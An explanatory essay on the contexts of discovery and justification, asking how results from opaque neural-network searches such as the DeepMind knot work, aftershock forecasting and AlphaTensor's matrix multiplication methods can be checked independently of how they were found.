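# Separating how a result was found from how it is justified when AI discoveries come from opaque search

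## What are the contexts of discovery and justification, and what makes a search opaque?

In the philosophy of science, the context of discovery is the process by which people reached a result or hypothesis. The context of justification is the evidence or argument that entitles anyone to accept it, however it was found. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938, and for decades philosophers used them mainly to distinguish their own work from that of historians and psychologists. The distinction now has a more practical use because neural networks guide searches that produce new mathematics, programs and scientific hypotheses. These searches are opaque because people cannot follow the reasons for the network's choices. Early examples are AlphaTensor, which found new procedures for multiplying matrices, and FunSearch, which searches for short programs. AI systems now write proofs as well.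 People have to decide whether to accept the results, and how much the obscurity of their origin should count.

### Kekulé's ring

The standard example is much older. In 1890 the chemist August Kekulé told an audience in Berlin that he had once dozed off by the fire in Ghent and seen chains of atoms twisting like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. He said he woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. He took from the vision the idea that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a closed ring. Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, dates the episode to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé described it. Kekulé published the theory only in 1865.

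In 1862 the evidence was against a ring structure for benzene. Chemists thought they could tell apart two isomers of benzene (compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements), and they believed in a relative of benzene with only five carbons. Given those reports, Rocke writes, the ring hypothesis "could not have survived". Work in 1863 and 1864 showed that the reports were wrong, and chemists began to see that replacing one hydrogen atom in benzene gives one product, while replacing two generally gives three. A symmetrical ring of six carbons predicts this pattern. All six positions are alike, so it makes no difference where the first substitute goes. The second can then sit next to it, one place further round, or opposite. Chemists could draw more than 200 structures for six carbons and six hydrogens, and the isomer counts gave them a reason to prefer the ring.

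So the same idea had poor support in 1862 and respectable support by 1865, though how Kekulé had come by it had not changed. Chemical evidence also exposed its faults. A ring with alternating single and double bonds should give two slightly different versions of a product with substituents on neighbouring carbons. The evidence pointed instead to complete symmetry, and in 1872 Kekulé suggested that the bonds rapidly change places. Historians still argue over the dream. Some think he made it up, one has called him a fraud, and Rocke is inclined to believe him, but their dispute doesn't affect the evidence for the structure. Kekulé drew much the same distinction himself. *August Kekulé* (Hafner, 1979) quotes him telling his listeners to learn to dream but to "beware of publishing our dreams" before the intellect had examined them.

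Anyone who cites Kekulé's dream as evidence for or against benzene's ring structure commits what logic textbooks call the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief merely by how it originated. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* uses Kekulé as its example. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses smoking bans. The fact that Nazi Germany had one is no argument against them, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

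That rebuttal works only because the independent evidence exists. When a stranger reports a fire two streets away, we may have nothing to go on but the stranger's honesty and eyesight, so it is sensible to ask about them. The fallacy is using the origin of a belief as a substitute for evidence that people could check directly.

### Reichenbach and Popper

In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) argued that no theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and faithful to how scientists actually think, because their mental operations are "vague and fluctuating" and may skip whole groups of steps that a complete exposition would need. He therefore left actual thinking to psychology and proposed that philosophers instead study what he called, following Rudolf Carnap, a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps from the thinker's starting point to the thinker's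 conclusion. He coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to mark the difference between, for example, how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the mathematician presents it to the public.

Reichenbach used the term "context of justification" somewhat differently from later writers. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that Reichenbach's reconstruction has to stay close to the original thought, so it keeps any logical errors but makes them visible. Deciding whether the argument holds is a separate step, which Reichenbach called the critical task. In his usage, a published proof with a gap still belongs to the context of justification. Most people today would say that such a proof fails to justify anything, which is the more useful way to talk when deciding whether to accept a result.

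Karl Popper, who corresponded with Reichenbach on these ideas, had drawn a similar distinction in German in 1934. In *The Problem of Induction*, part of the English version, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) left to empirical psychology the question of how a new idea occurs to someone, whether the idea is a scientific theory or a musical theme. The logical questions are whether a statement can be justified, whether it is testable, and whether it contradicts statements already accepted. Testing, in Popper's account, starts from the idea and requires no information about where it came from. The scientist deduces predictions from the theory, prefers those that the current theory contradicts, and compares them with experiment. A false prediction counts against the new theory, and a true one supports it only for the time being.

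Popper held that there is no logical method of having new ideas, but Reichenbach wrote in 1938 that scientists' discoveries follow the principle of induction to a surprising degree. Schiemann's *Inductive Justification and Discovery* traces how Reichenbach, in his later writings, came to doubt that anyone could give discovery a rational basis. Which of them was right hardly matters for assessing a finished claim.

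Both mainly oppose an older view, that the right method of finding something also proves it. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton held versions of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes their methods as having "probative force", meaning that they validated new knowledge as well as leading to it. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, retells the philosopher Larry Laudan's history of the dispute between "generators", who look to the procedure behind a claim, and "consequentialists", who compare its consequences with observation. The generators' approach works for some methods, such as long division, where correct working is itself a reason to believe the answer. A neural network that proposes a candidate offers no comparable guarantee, so support for its results has to come from comparing their consequences with observation.

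### Several distinctions under one name

Much of the later quarrel arose because people used Reichenbach's labels for different things. In a paper of 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene found seven distinctions going by the one name. Some concern academic territory, such as the border between history and philosophy, and a person can reject those without touching the matter of evidence. Three need separating here:

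- *Two processes in time.* Scientists first find a hypothesis and afterwards justify it.
- *A process and a standard of assessment.* What scientists did is one thing, and the norms that a justification has to meet are another.
- *Description and evaluation.* These are two perspectives on a claim, one asking what happened and the other whether the claim deserves acceptance.

The weakest version of the distinction treats discovery and justification as successive stages. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that the two contexts cannot be separated, and Aufrecht lists Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, among those who objected that scientists generate, test and justify ideas at the same time. Kekulé's case supports them. His draft lay among his papers for nearly a year while the field developed, and it would be hard to name the day he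 stopped discovering and began justifying. The overlap is even clearer in machine search, where a program such as FunSearch's evaluator steers the search by scoring candidates as it runs.

Hoyningen-Huene's remedy was a "lean" distinction that keeps only the contrast between description and evaluation. Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Aufrecht quotes, turned it into two questions about any claim p: how did someone come to accept p, and is p justified? For machine search, the most convenient versions of these questions are how the system reached the result and what supports it.

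In this form the distinction survives the objection, because the same event can be part of both how a result was found and how it is justified. The isomer counts of 1864 are part of how Kekulé came to publish. They are also evidence for the ring, and they would be equally good evidence if he had never heard of them and a rival had made the argument. Likewise, a test in the middle of a search can guide the next step and also support the claim, and a reader can judge how strong that support is by examining the test, without reconstructing how it guided the search.

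Critics could better argue that nobody can settle whether a claim is justified without knowing some of its history. The lean version is compatible with this argument, because it only distinguishes the two questions and allows that the answer to one may bear on the other in a particular case. Hoyningen-Huene took the lean version to be the common core. Aufrecht doubts this, because Reichenbach's own distinction does not fit it, but agrees that the lean version can be useful.

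### What makes a search opaque

A machine can search without being opaque. BACON, a program that Herbert Simon and colleagues described in 1981, recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion from data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it used rules of thumb, such as noting when a quantity stays constant or when two quantities are linearly related. People had written these rules and could read them.

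The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, those that bear on whether to believe its output. Opacity in this sense depends partly on the person and can change over time, so better tools could reduce it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives a stronger form, in which it is impossible for a scientist to know all of these elements. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers on AI use the word sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people trying to understand it.

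Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what exactly people would have to know, and separates three things:

- *Algorithmic transparency*, which Creel also calls functional, is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models tend to lose it as modellers add local fixes that work but have no theoretical motive.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Cosmologists who put the same model through two standard software packages uncovered coding errors that their field had not noticed.
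- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and no amount of reading the program would reveal it.

Having any one of these does not bring the others with it.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The simplest network, the perceptron, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with few inputs is not opaque, because its rule can be read directly from its weights and threshold. With two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the rule "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes the rule to "or".

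A modern network may have billions of weights, and as Duede stresses, every one of them can be inspected. With enough patience, a person could do all the arithmetic and work out what output the network gives for a particular input. They still wouldn't know why it gives that output, how much each unit contributed, or why a different network might answer differently. Creel traces this gap to there being two algorithms. Programmers know the learning algorithm because they chose it, but the algorithm the network has learned is encoded in its weights. Nobody wrote that algorithm down as a rule, and in general nobody can extract a rule from the weights.

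Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that checking a long computation line by line could take more than a lifetime, so transparency "in principle" does not help in practice. Creel adds that even a completed check would not show how the steps work together, which is what the observer wanted to know. A search is therefore opaque when people cannot follow why the system guiding it makes the choices it does, even if they have a complete log of every calculation. Duede argues that this opacity often does not matter for accepting the result.

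### Claim, system, certificate, checker

Pierre de Fermat thought 4,294,967,297 was prime, but about a century later Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides it, with 6,700,417 as the other factor. A reader can check this by multiplying 6,700,417 by 600, which gives 4,020,250,200, and then by 41, which gives 274,717,097. The two products add up to 4,294,967,297. The check would be the same if the factors had come from a neural network, a lucky guess or a dream.

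Four parts are in play here, and they recur whenever somebody has to judge the output of a search.

| Part | What it is | The factors | The benzene ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that people are to accept or reject | 4,294,967,297 is not prime | The six carbons form a closed ring |
| System | Whoever or whatever produced it | Euler, or a network | Kekulé, half asleep |
| Certificate | An output that carries what is needed to check the claim without access to the system | The pair 641 and 6,700,417 | None |
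| Checker | The procedure, program or person that tests the output, independently of the system | Anyone who can multiply | Chemists counting isomers |

The certificate makes knowledge of the system unnecessary, but only for the claim it certifies. The multiplication shows that the number has these two factors, but not that 6,700,417 is itself prime or that whatever found the pair would succeed with the next number. Suppose the system instead reports only that some other large number *is* prime. Mathematicians have certificates for primality, but neither this report nor the system's failure to find factors is one, so a person who accepts the claim is trusting the system's record.

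Checkers can also make mistakes, since people drop digits in long multiplication and programs have bugs. The remedy is a second checker, as with the two cosmology packages. The check must be independent of the system that proposed the factors, but it requires no insight into how that system works. If the network that produced the factors also outputs a statement that it has multiplied them and the product is correct, that statement does not count as a check.

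Benzene is a harder case because the idea had no certificate. Chemists gathered evidence for it in the laboratory, one compound at a time, and the reports of 1862 had already shown that such evidence could be wrong.

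## Does a result need a transparent origin to be justified?

Chemists could evaluate the isomer counts without explaining how a dream had given Kekulé the idea of a ring. Duede argues that scientists can treat a neural network the same way, provided they use its output for the right purpose. Other philosophers had reasoned that if nobody can explain why a network gives the answers it does, scientists will struggle to justify anything they learn from it. Duede thinks this is true of only some uses of networks.

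### Duede's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Trained networks are opaque.
2. Scientists who present a network's output as a finding owe reasons for it. If those reasons lie in the network's internal logic, opacity stops anyone from evaluating them.
3. Good results on test data give some support to an output, but in most disciplines that support falls short of what it takes to accept a claim.
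4. An output can instead serve as a reason to investigate one hypothesis before another, and for that purpose good results on test data are enough.
5. If scientists then establish the hypothesis by means distinct from those that suggested it, the justification does not depend on the network.

Opacity therefore matters when the output is itself the claim, as in a medical diagnosis or a predicted protein structure, but not when the output only points scientists to a claim they then support in some other way.

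The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Duede concedes in a footnote that it assumes there are no good grounds for relying on a network apart from its internal logic and its test results, and adds that nobody has yet established any such grounds. But only the pessimistic half of the conclusion needs this premise. Even if test results alone could sometimes justify an output, a hypothesis that scientists had established independently would be just as well justified. The optimistic half depends on the fifth premise, so it applies to a real case only if scientists did use distinct means to establish the hypothesis.

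### A theorem about knots

Duede's first case comes from mathematics, where a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when someone moves or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the loop, which for most knots has a natural curved geometry called hyperbolic. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered relationship between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

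The team of university mathematicians and researchers at the AI company DeepMind computed invariants for more than two million knots. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. On knots kept out of the training data, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and never off by more than 2. They then calculated how strongly a small change in each input affected the network's error, on average. Three measurements stood out, and a second network given only those three did as well as the first.

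All three describe the surface of a tube around the knot. One loop on this surface, the meridian, goes round the tube the short way, and another, the longitude, runs along the length of the knot. Cut open and laid flat, the surface is a parallelogram. One side is a real number λ, for the longitude, and the other is a complex number μ = a + bi, for the meridian. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

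slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa/(a² + b²)

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For a rectangle, a is 0, so the slope is 0 too. The slope turned out to be roughly twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so its slope is about −18.6, while twice its signature of −8 is −16. A simple linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope captured everything the network had found.

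The mathematicians first conjectured that a knot's volume limits the gap between the two numbers. For some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K, with signature σ(K), would satisfy

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team found counterexamples after generating about 36,000 more knots from braids of a special form, chosen to break the conjecture. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the full proof, gives a construction that shows the failure clearly. The construction adds q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction. For large q, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, so the gap between them is about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so the conjecture fails for every choice of constants.

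The theorem that they finally proved uses one more measurement, the injectivity radius. This is roughly the size of ball that fits around every point of the space, leaving aside a region close to the knot, without running into itself. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The injectivity radius of the heavily twisted knots shrinks as the number of twists grows, so the bound allows the gap. Experiments suggest that c = 0.3 may be large enough, but the proof shows only that some constant works.

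The proof starts by constructing a surface whose edge follows the knot, and shows that the volume and injectivity radius limit how complicated this surface has to be. It then applies an older theorem by Gordon and Litherland that computes the signature from any such surface as the sum of two terms. One term is close to half the slope, and the complexity of the surface limits the other. No step uses the network, its accuracy or the datasets. A reader could check the whole proof without knowing that a network was involved, so the case fully meets Duede's fifth premise.

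The false conjecture shows why the third and fourth premises set different standards. Evidence from a very large number of knots was a good reason to look for a theorem, but it also fit a false statement. Davies and colleagues caution that what a network learns holds only for the kind of examples they sampled, and the braids were of a different kind.

Duede argues that when the mathematicians measured the network's response to each input, they only ranked inputs that people could already read, and did not look inside the network. Duede adds that trying combinations of inputs one after another would have identified the same three. That seems right, but it raises the question of what the network was for. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in two of them. Because there were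 only twelve or so inputs, three of which mattered, Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Davis also points out that the work became famous because of the AI, which gave everyone involved a reason to play up its role. If Davis is right, the theorem is just as secure, but the case is a weaker example of a discovery that needed an opaque system.

A second result from the same project is better. Here the network had to predict a short polynomial from a graph with as many as 362,880 nodes, and Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have worked. Analysis of the network showed that certain edges of the graph mattered more than the mathematicians had expected. This led them to a formula that produces the polynomial once the graph is split in a particular way. They proved that every graph has at least one such split that gives the right answer. They also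 conjectured that all such splits do, and a computer check of about three million graphs found no exception. Given what happened with the knots, those three million cases are a reason to try to prove the conjecture, but they don't replace a proof.

### Aftershocks

Duede's second case is from seismology, where scientists have to rely on observation instead of proof. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into cells. The network estimated the probability of an aftershock in each cell from twelve numbers that described how the earthquake had changed the stress there.

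The researchers compared forecasts by AUC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen cell with an aftershock above a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The most widely used physical criterion, the change in Coulomb stress, scored 0.58, and the network scored 0.85.

According to Duede, this gap gave the researchers good reason to think they could improve the theory. They compared the network's forecasts with a range of known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. The improved theory then had to gain acceptance in the usual way, by fitting first principles, helping to explain aftershocks and predicting them better than the old theory did. Whether the network represented the three quantities internally made no difference.

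Later criticism undermines much of this story. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that the same research group had already ranked these stress measures in 2017, without deep learning, with scores of about 0.85. The network had therefore directed attention to something its makers already knew. Mignan and Broccardo also replaced the network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, with a single artificial neuron that had two parameters, used one measure of stress, and also scored 0.85.

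Another single neuron did slightly better, at 0.86, without using stress. Its inputs were a cell's distance from the rupture and the fault's average slip. Its rule is simple enough to work out by hand. The estimated probability of an aftershock falls to one half about 24 kilometres from the rupture if the fault slipped one metre, and about 77 kilometres from it if the fault slipped ten metres. None of these models would make a good alarm. Only 5.4% of the cells to which the network gave a probability above one half had aftershocks, and the simple models did no better.

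The established theory's low score is also in doubt. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests that it may reflect an assumption about how much of the regional stress an earthquake releases. Under a different assumption, Coulomb stress might also score about 0.85, although Mignan calls this speculation. If it is correct, the gap that made the theory seem open to improvement came from how the researchers calculated the stress.

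In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Shah (2019), a data scientist, raised a separate complaint about the data. Shah found that the network scored much higher on the test data than on its training data, which is abnormal, and suspected that information had leaked between the two sets. Shah sent the analysis to *Nature*, which had published the study. The journal saw no need for a correction, on the grounds that the researchers were mainly using machine learning as a "tool to extract insight into the natural world" and were less concerned with the design of the algorithm. It later published a version of Mignan and Broccardo's comment, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Brendan Meade, the study's senior author.

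The journal's answer to Shah resembles Duede's argument and is too lenient. If a leak had inflated the network's score, the researchers had less reason to believe a better theory existed. The stress measures were scored on the same earthquakes, so a fault in the data could have inflated their scores too. A proof about knots doesn't depend on the data that suggested it, but here discovery and testing relied on overlapping data.

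Duede is still right that nobody had to understand the network to judge the stress measures. Mignan and Broccardo compared the measures with simpler alternatives without interpreting the network's 13,451 parameters. But opacity did some harm at the stage where Duede considers it harmless. Nobody could tell from those parameters that a rule with two or three parameters would forecast equally well, and the network's success suggested a complicated pattern when a simple one was enough. A misleading hint wastes time in mathematics, but the search for a proof will usually expose it. It can last longer in an observational science because the hint and the test may share the same flaws.

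### A rule against black boxes in justification

Duede describes what scientists can do with opaque systems. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi proposes that as long as AI systems are black boxes, scientists should use them in the context of discovery but not in the context of justification. Mizrahi presents this as a preliminary guideline, to last until explainable systems become normal.

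The case for requiring a transparent origin rests partly on the usual warning against the genetic fallacy. "The computer said so" should no more count as a scientific reason than the word of any other authority. The case also rests on a much stronger premise. Mizrahi holds that "there can be no justification for the outputs of AI black boxes" because nobody can explain how such systems work, and that without this explanation people cannot test or confirm the outputs.

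Yet Mizrahi also writes that scientists should not dismiss an idea because it came from a black box, but should test it by established methods that are transparent to the scientific community. This conflicts with the claim that a black box's outputs cannot be tested, since an idea that comes from a black box is one of its outputs. Some outputs plainly can be tested, such as the factors of Fermat's number.

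The conflict disappears if "output" has two meanings. It can mean the statement the system produced, or the fact that the system produced it, used as evidence that the statement is true. Mizrahi has good grounds for distrusting the second. If the only support for a claim is that an opaque system generated it, people need some reason to rely on the system, and they can't get one from its inner workings. But this is no reason to think the statement itself can't be tested. The rule needs only the weaker premise that a claim is not justified merely because a black box produced it.

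With that premise, the rule should apply to unsupported outputs, not to whole systems. Suppose a network had written the proof of the knot theorem as well as suggesting the conjecture. A strict reading of the rule would forbid this, because the network would have produced the justification. But mathematicians could check the proof line by line, and it would be as good as the same proof from a human author. They should refuse to accept an unproved conjecture just because the network labels it true.

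Mizrahi also complains that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, supplies no theory of why proteins fold as they do. The complaint is fair, but it concerns explanation, and researchers can test in the laboratory whether a predicted structure is correct without such a theory.

### Can scientists keep finding and testing apart?

Duede and Mizrahi both assume that we can tell which role an output plays. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, revives the objection that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists choose which hints to follow partly by considering a method's record, what theory leads them to expect, and whether the outputs are reliable enough to build on, and these are already judgements about justification. Rathkopf argues that AlphaFold won funding because its developers had theoretical grounds, even before large-scale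 testing, to expect reliable predictions, and not merely because it suggested interesting hypotheses.

Duede's account is compatible with much of this. It allows for a preliminary appraisal of a network's outputs, and it treats accuracy on test data as the reason for following them up. Rathkopf also attributes to Duede the view that AI is fundamentally a tool for discovery, but Duede claims only that scientists can use networks this way, and accepts that they sometimes treat an output as the finding itself. Duede's example is protein structure prediction, so AlphaFold falls outside the cases in which Duede considers opacity harmless.

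Discovery and justification were intertwined in the knot project too. The braids that refuted the first conjecture also led the mathematicians towards the second, and Davies and colleagues describe their method as iterative rather than as a single series of steps. But the project ended with a proof that was independent of everything that had led to it. Duede needs only the lean version of the distinction between discovery and justification, which allows for such overlap.

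The objection has more force when a result comes without anything like a proof. Scientists may use thousands of a model's outputs in further work after testing only a few. The untested outputs are then more than hints, because later conclusions depend on them, yet nobody has supported them individually by other means. For such cases, Rathkopf proposes assessing the whole workflow around the model. Duede's argument is of little help here because its fifth premise fails.

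### Why accept opaque reasoning from people?

Human thought is opaque too. Kekulé could not have explained how his brain came up with the ring structure of benzene, and nobody can read a colleague's reasoning from the activity of their neurons. If scientists accept people's explanations despite this, it may seem unfair to ask for more from machines.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, answers that social arrangements make up for people's opacity. Scientists whose explanations prove unreliable lose credibility, and the scientific community can exclude those who commit misconduct. Colleagues can also ask follow-up questions and challenge assumptions. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have no career or reputation to lose, and their answers to questions may not reflect how they reached a result. As a substitute, Mo proposes a workflow that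 automatically records what an agent did, including its instructions, its data and the links between evidence and conclusions. Mo does not think the knot theorem needed any of this, because the proof made the network's opacity irrelevant.

This explains well why scientists take one another's word, for instance that somebody ran the experiment described in a paper. It doesn't apply to hunches, which scientists generally test, as they would test a suggestion from a network. The difference between people and machines therefore matters mainly where others have to rely on a report they cannot check themselves.

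Scientists who publish a result obtained with AI can still be called to account, and the aftershock dispute gives some idea of how well that works. Shah questioned the researchers and then the journal, but no correction followed. According to Synced (2019), a technology news site, the researchers were at times acerbic in their response and questioned Shah's knowledge of earthquakes. The criticism that *Nature* did publish depended less on anyone's reputation than on the researchers having put their model and data online. Mignan and Broccardo could reproduce the forecasts and match them with a single neuron, without having to ask anyone how the network had arrived at its answers.

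## How is an algorithm found by AlphaTensor checked?

Mignan and Broccardo needed the original model and data to reproduce the aftershock forecasts. Checking a new method for multiplying matrices requires neither, because the method is a table of numbers that anyone can test with arithmetic. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that uses a neural network to guide its search for such tables. One method it found multiplies 4×4 matrices with fewer multiplications than the previous best method, which dates from 1969, though only in a restricted kind of arithmetic.

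### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, combines each row of A with each column of B. The top left entry of the product C is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

The other three entries also take two multiplications each, for eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply the matrices with seven. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Strassen reportedly set out to prove this was impossible, and eventually realised why he couldn't.

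The saving matters because the entries can be matrices too. To multiply two large matrices, a computer can cut each into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a 2×2 matrix, and apply the same method to each of the seven block products. Doubling the matrix size then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so N×N matrices take roughly N^2.81 operations instead of N³ (2.81 is the logarithm of 7 to base 2). The number of additions hardly affects this exponent, so mathematicians usually count only multiplications. For 4×4 matrices, two rounds of Strassen's method take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method.

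These are Strassen's seven products, with the entries of C to which each one contributes:

| Product | Add to | Subtract from |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁, c₂₂ | |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₁₂, c₂₂ | |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₁₁, c₂₁ | |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | c₁₂ | c₁₁ |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | c₂₂ | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ | |

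It isn't obvious why this should work, but it is easy to check that it does. The table gives c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. Multiplying out the brackets:

- m₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- m₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
- −m₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- m₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs. The two that remain are a₁₁b₁₁ and a₁₂b₂₁, as required.

### The check as a sum of tensors

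The same check can be written in a form that works for matrices of any size. For 2×2 matrices, there are 16 ways to multiply an entry of A by an entry of B, and each product could appear in any of the four entries of C, so there are 64 coefficients to check. Eight should be 1, because the schoolbook formulas contain eight products, and the other 56 should be 0. These 64 correct values, arranged in a 4×4×4 cube, are called the matrix multiplication tensor. For instance, the value at position (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁) is 1 because a₁₂b₂₁ is one of the terms in c₁₁.

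Each row of Strassen's table also fills a cube. A row consists of three lists of numbers: u gives the amount of each a in the first bracket, v the amount of each b in the second, and w the amount of the product that goes to each c. For m₁ all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1). The number at any position in the row's cube is the corresponding u times v times w. Mathematicians write this three-way product as u ⊗ v ⊗ w and call it a rank-one tensor. A method with R multiplications is correct if its R cubes add up to the fixed one:

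T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + u₂ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ w₂ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

For example, the total at position (a₂₂, b₂₂, c₁₁) should be 0. Only two of Strassen's products contribute there. The row for m₁ gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the row for m₇ gives −1 × 1 × 1 = −1, so they cancel.

For 4×4 matrices, each list has 16 numbers, and the cube has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 positions. Checking a method with 47 products means adding 47 small numbers at each position. Each of these is a product of three list entries, so the check computes about 190,000 of them. A few lines of code can do this almost instantly, and a sceptic can write those lines from scratch.

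If all 64 coefficients are correct, the algorithm works for every pair of 2×2 matrices, because the letters can stand for any numbers. By contrast, the three million graphs that fit the conjecture in the last section left open whether the next graph would fit. The letters can also stand for blocks, which are themselves matrices, so the order of multiplication matters, and each product keeps the a's on the left and the b's on the right. The check doesn't depend on how Strassen thought of the seven products, and it would be the same if a neural network had found them.

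### How AlphaTensor searches

AlphaTensor treats the search for a short sum as a single-player game. Each position is a tensor, and the game starts from the fixed tensor T. On each move, the player chooses three lists u, v and w, with entries from a small set such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the program subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the current tensor. The player wins when every entry of the tensor is zero. The player loses one point per move, and a player who runs out of moves loses additional points based on an estimate of how many more moves the remaining tensor would need.

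Strassen's method takes seven moves in this game, and the schoolbook method takes eight. The game is difficult partly because a good move can increase the number of non-zero entries. Strassen's first move, subtracting the cube for m₁, clears two of the eight 1s in T but puts −1 in six places that held 0, so the number of non-zero entries rises from eight to twelve. A player who always chose the move that left the fewest non-zero entries would never make it. There are also too many possible moves to try them all. For 4×4 matrices, a move consists of three lists of 16 entries, so even if each entry can only be 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁸ choices, or about 280 trillion, for a single move.

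The network narrows this down. It takes the current tensor and recent moves as input and produces a sample of promising moves and an estimate of the score the player can still expect. A tree search then tries out sequences of moves from the current position. It returns more often to moves the network rates highly, but also tries some moves it has rarely tried. After many trials, AlphaTensor makes a move, favouring those the search visited most. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, used the same combination of network and tree search to master chess and Go.

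AlphaTensor's network trains on its finished games and on 5 million artificial puzzles. Each puzzle is made by adding up random simple pieces, so its solution is already known, whereas splitting a given tensor into few simple pieces is hard. The researchers also rewrote the target tensor in about 100,000 different coordinate systems, so that a solution found in any one of them could be translated back to the original. Training took about a week.

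This search is opaque because nobody can tell why the network prefers some moves to others. However, each finished game produces a list of moves. If the game ended at zero, those moves add up to T, so the list is a certificate that anyone can check by adding up the moves. If a bug in the game had let the network reach zero illegitimately, the moves in the published lists would not add up to T.

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and found methods for several matrix sizes that need fewer multiplications than the best previously known. In arithmetic modulo 2, which treats every even number as 0 and every odd number as 1, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 instead of 80.

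### Other number systems

Modulo 2, 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 equals −1, so each of the 4,096 totals only has to be correctly odd or even. Suppose three of the 47 products each contribute 1 at a position where the total should be 1. The total is 3, which passes modulo 2 but is wrong in ordinary arithmetic. Changing one sign would fix that position, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the signs would have to work at all 4,096 positions at once. The 47-multiplication method works only modulo 2, and passing the check there does not justify using it on ordinary numbers.

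Moving a method from ordinary arithmetic to another number system is safer than the reverse. If a method uses only whole-number coefficients and every total is exactly 0 or 1, the totals stay correct in other number systems. The methods that AlphaTensor found in ordinary arithmetic meet these conditions.

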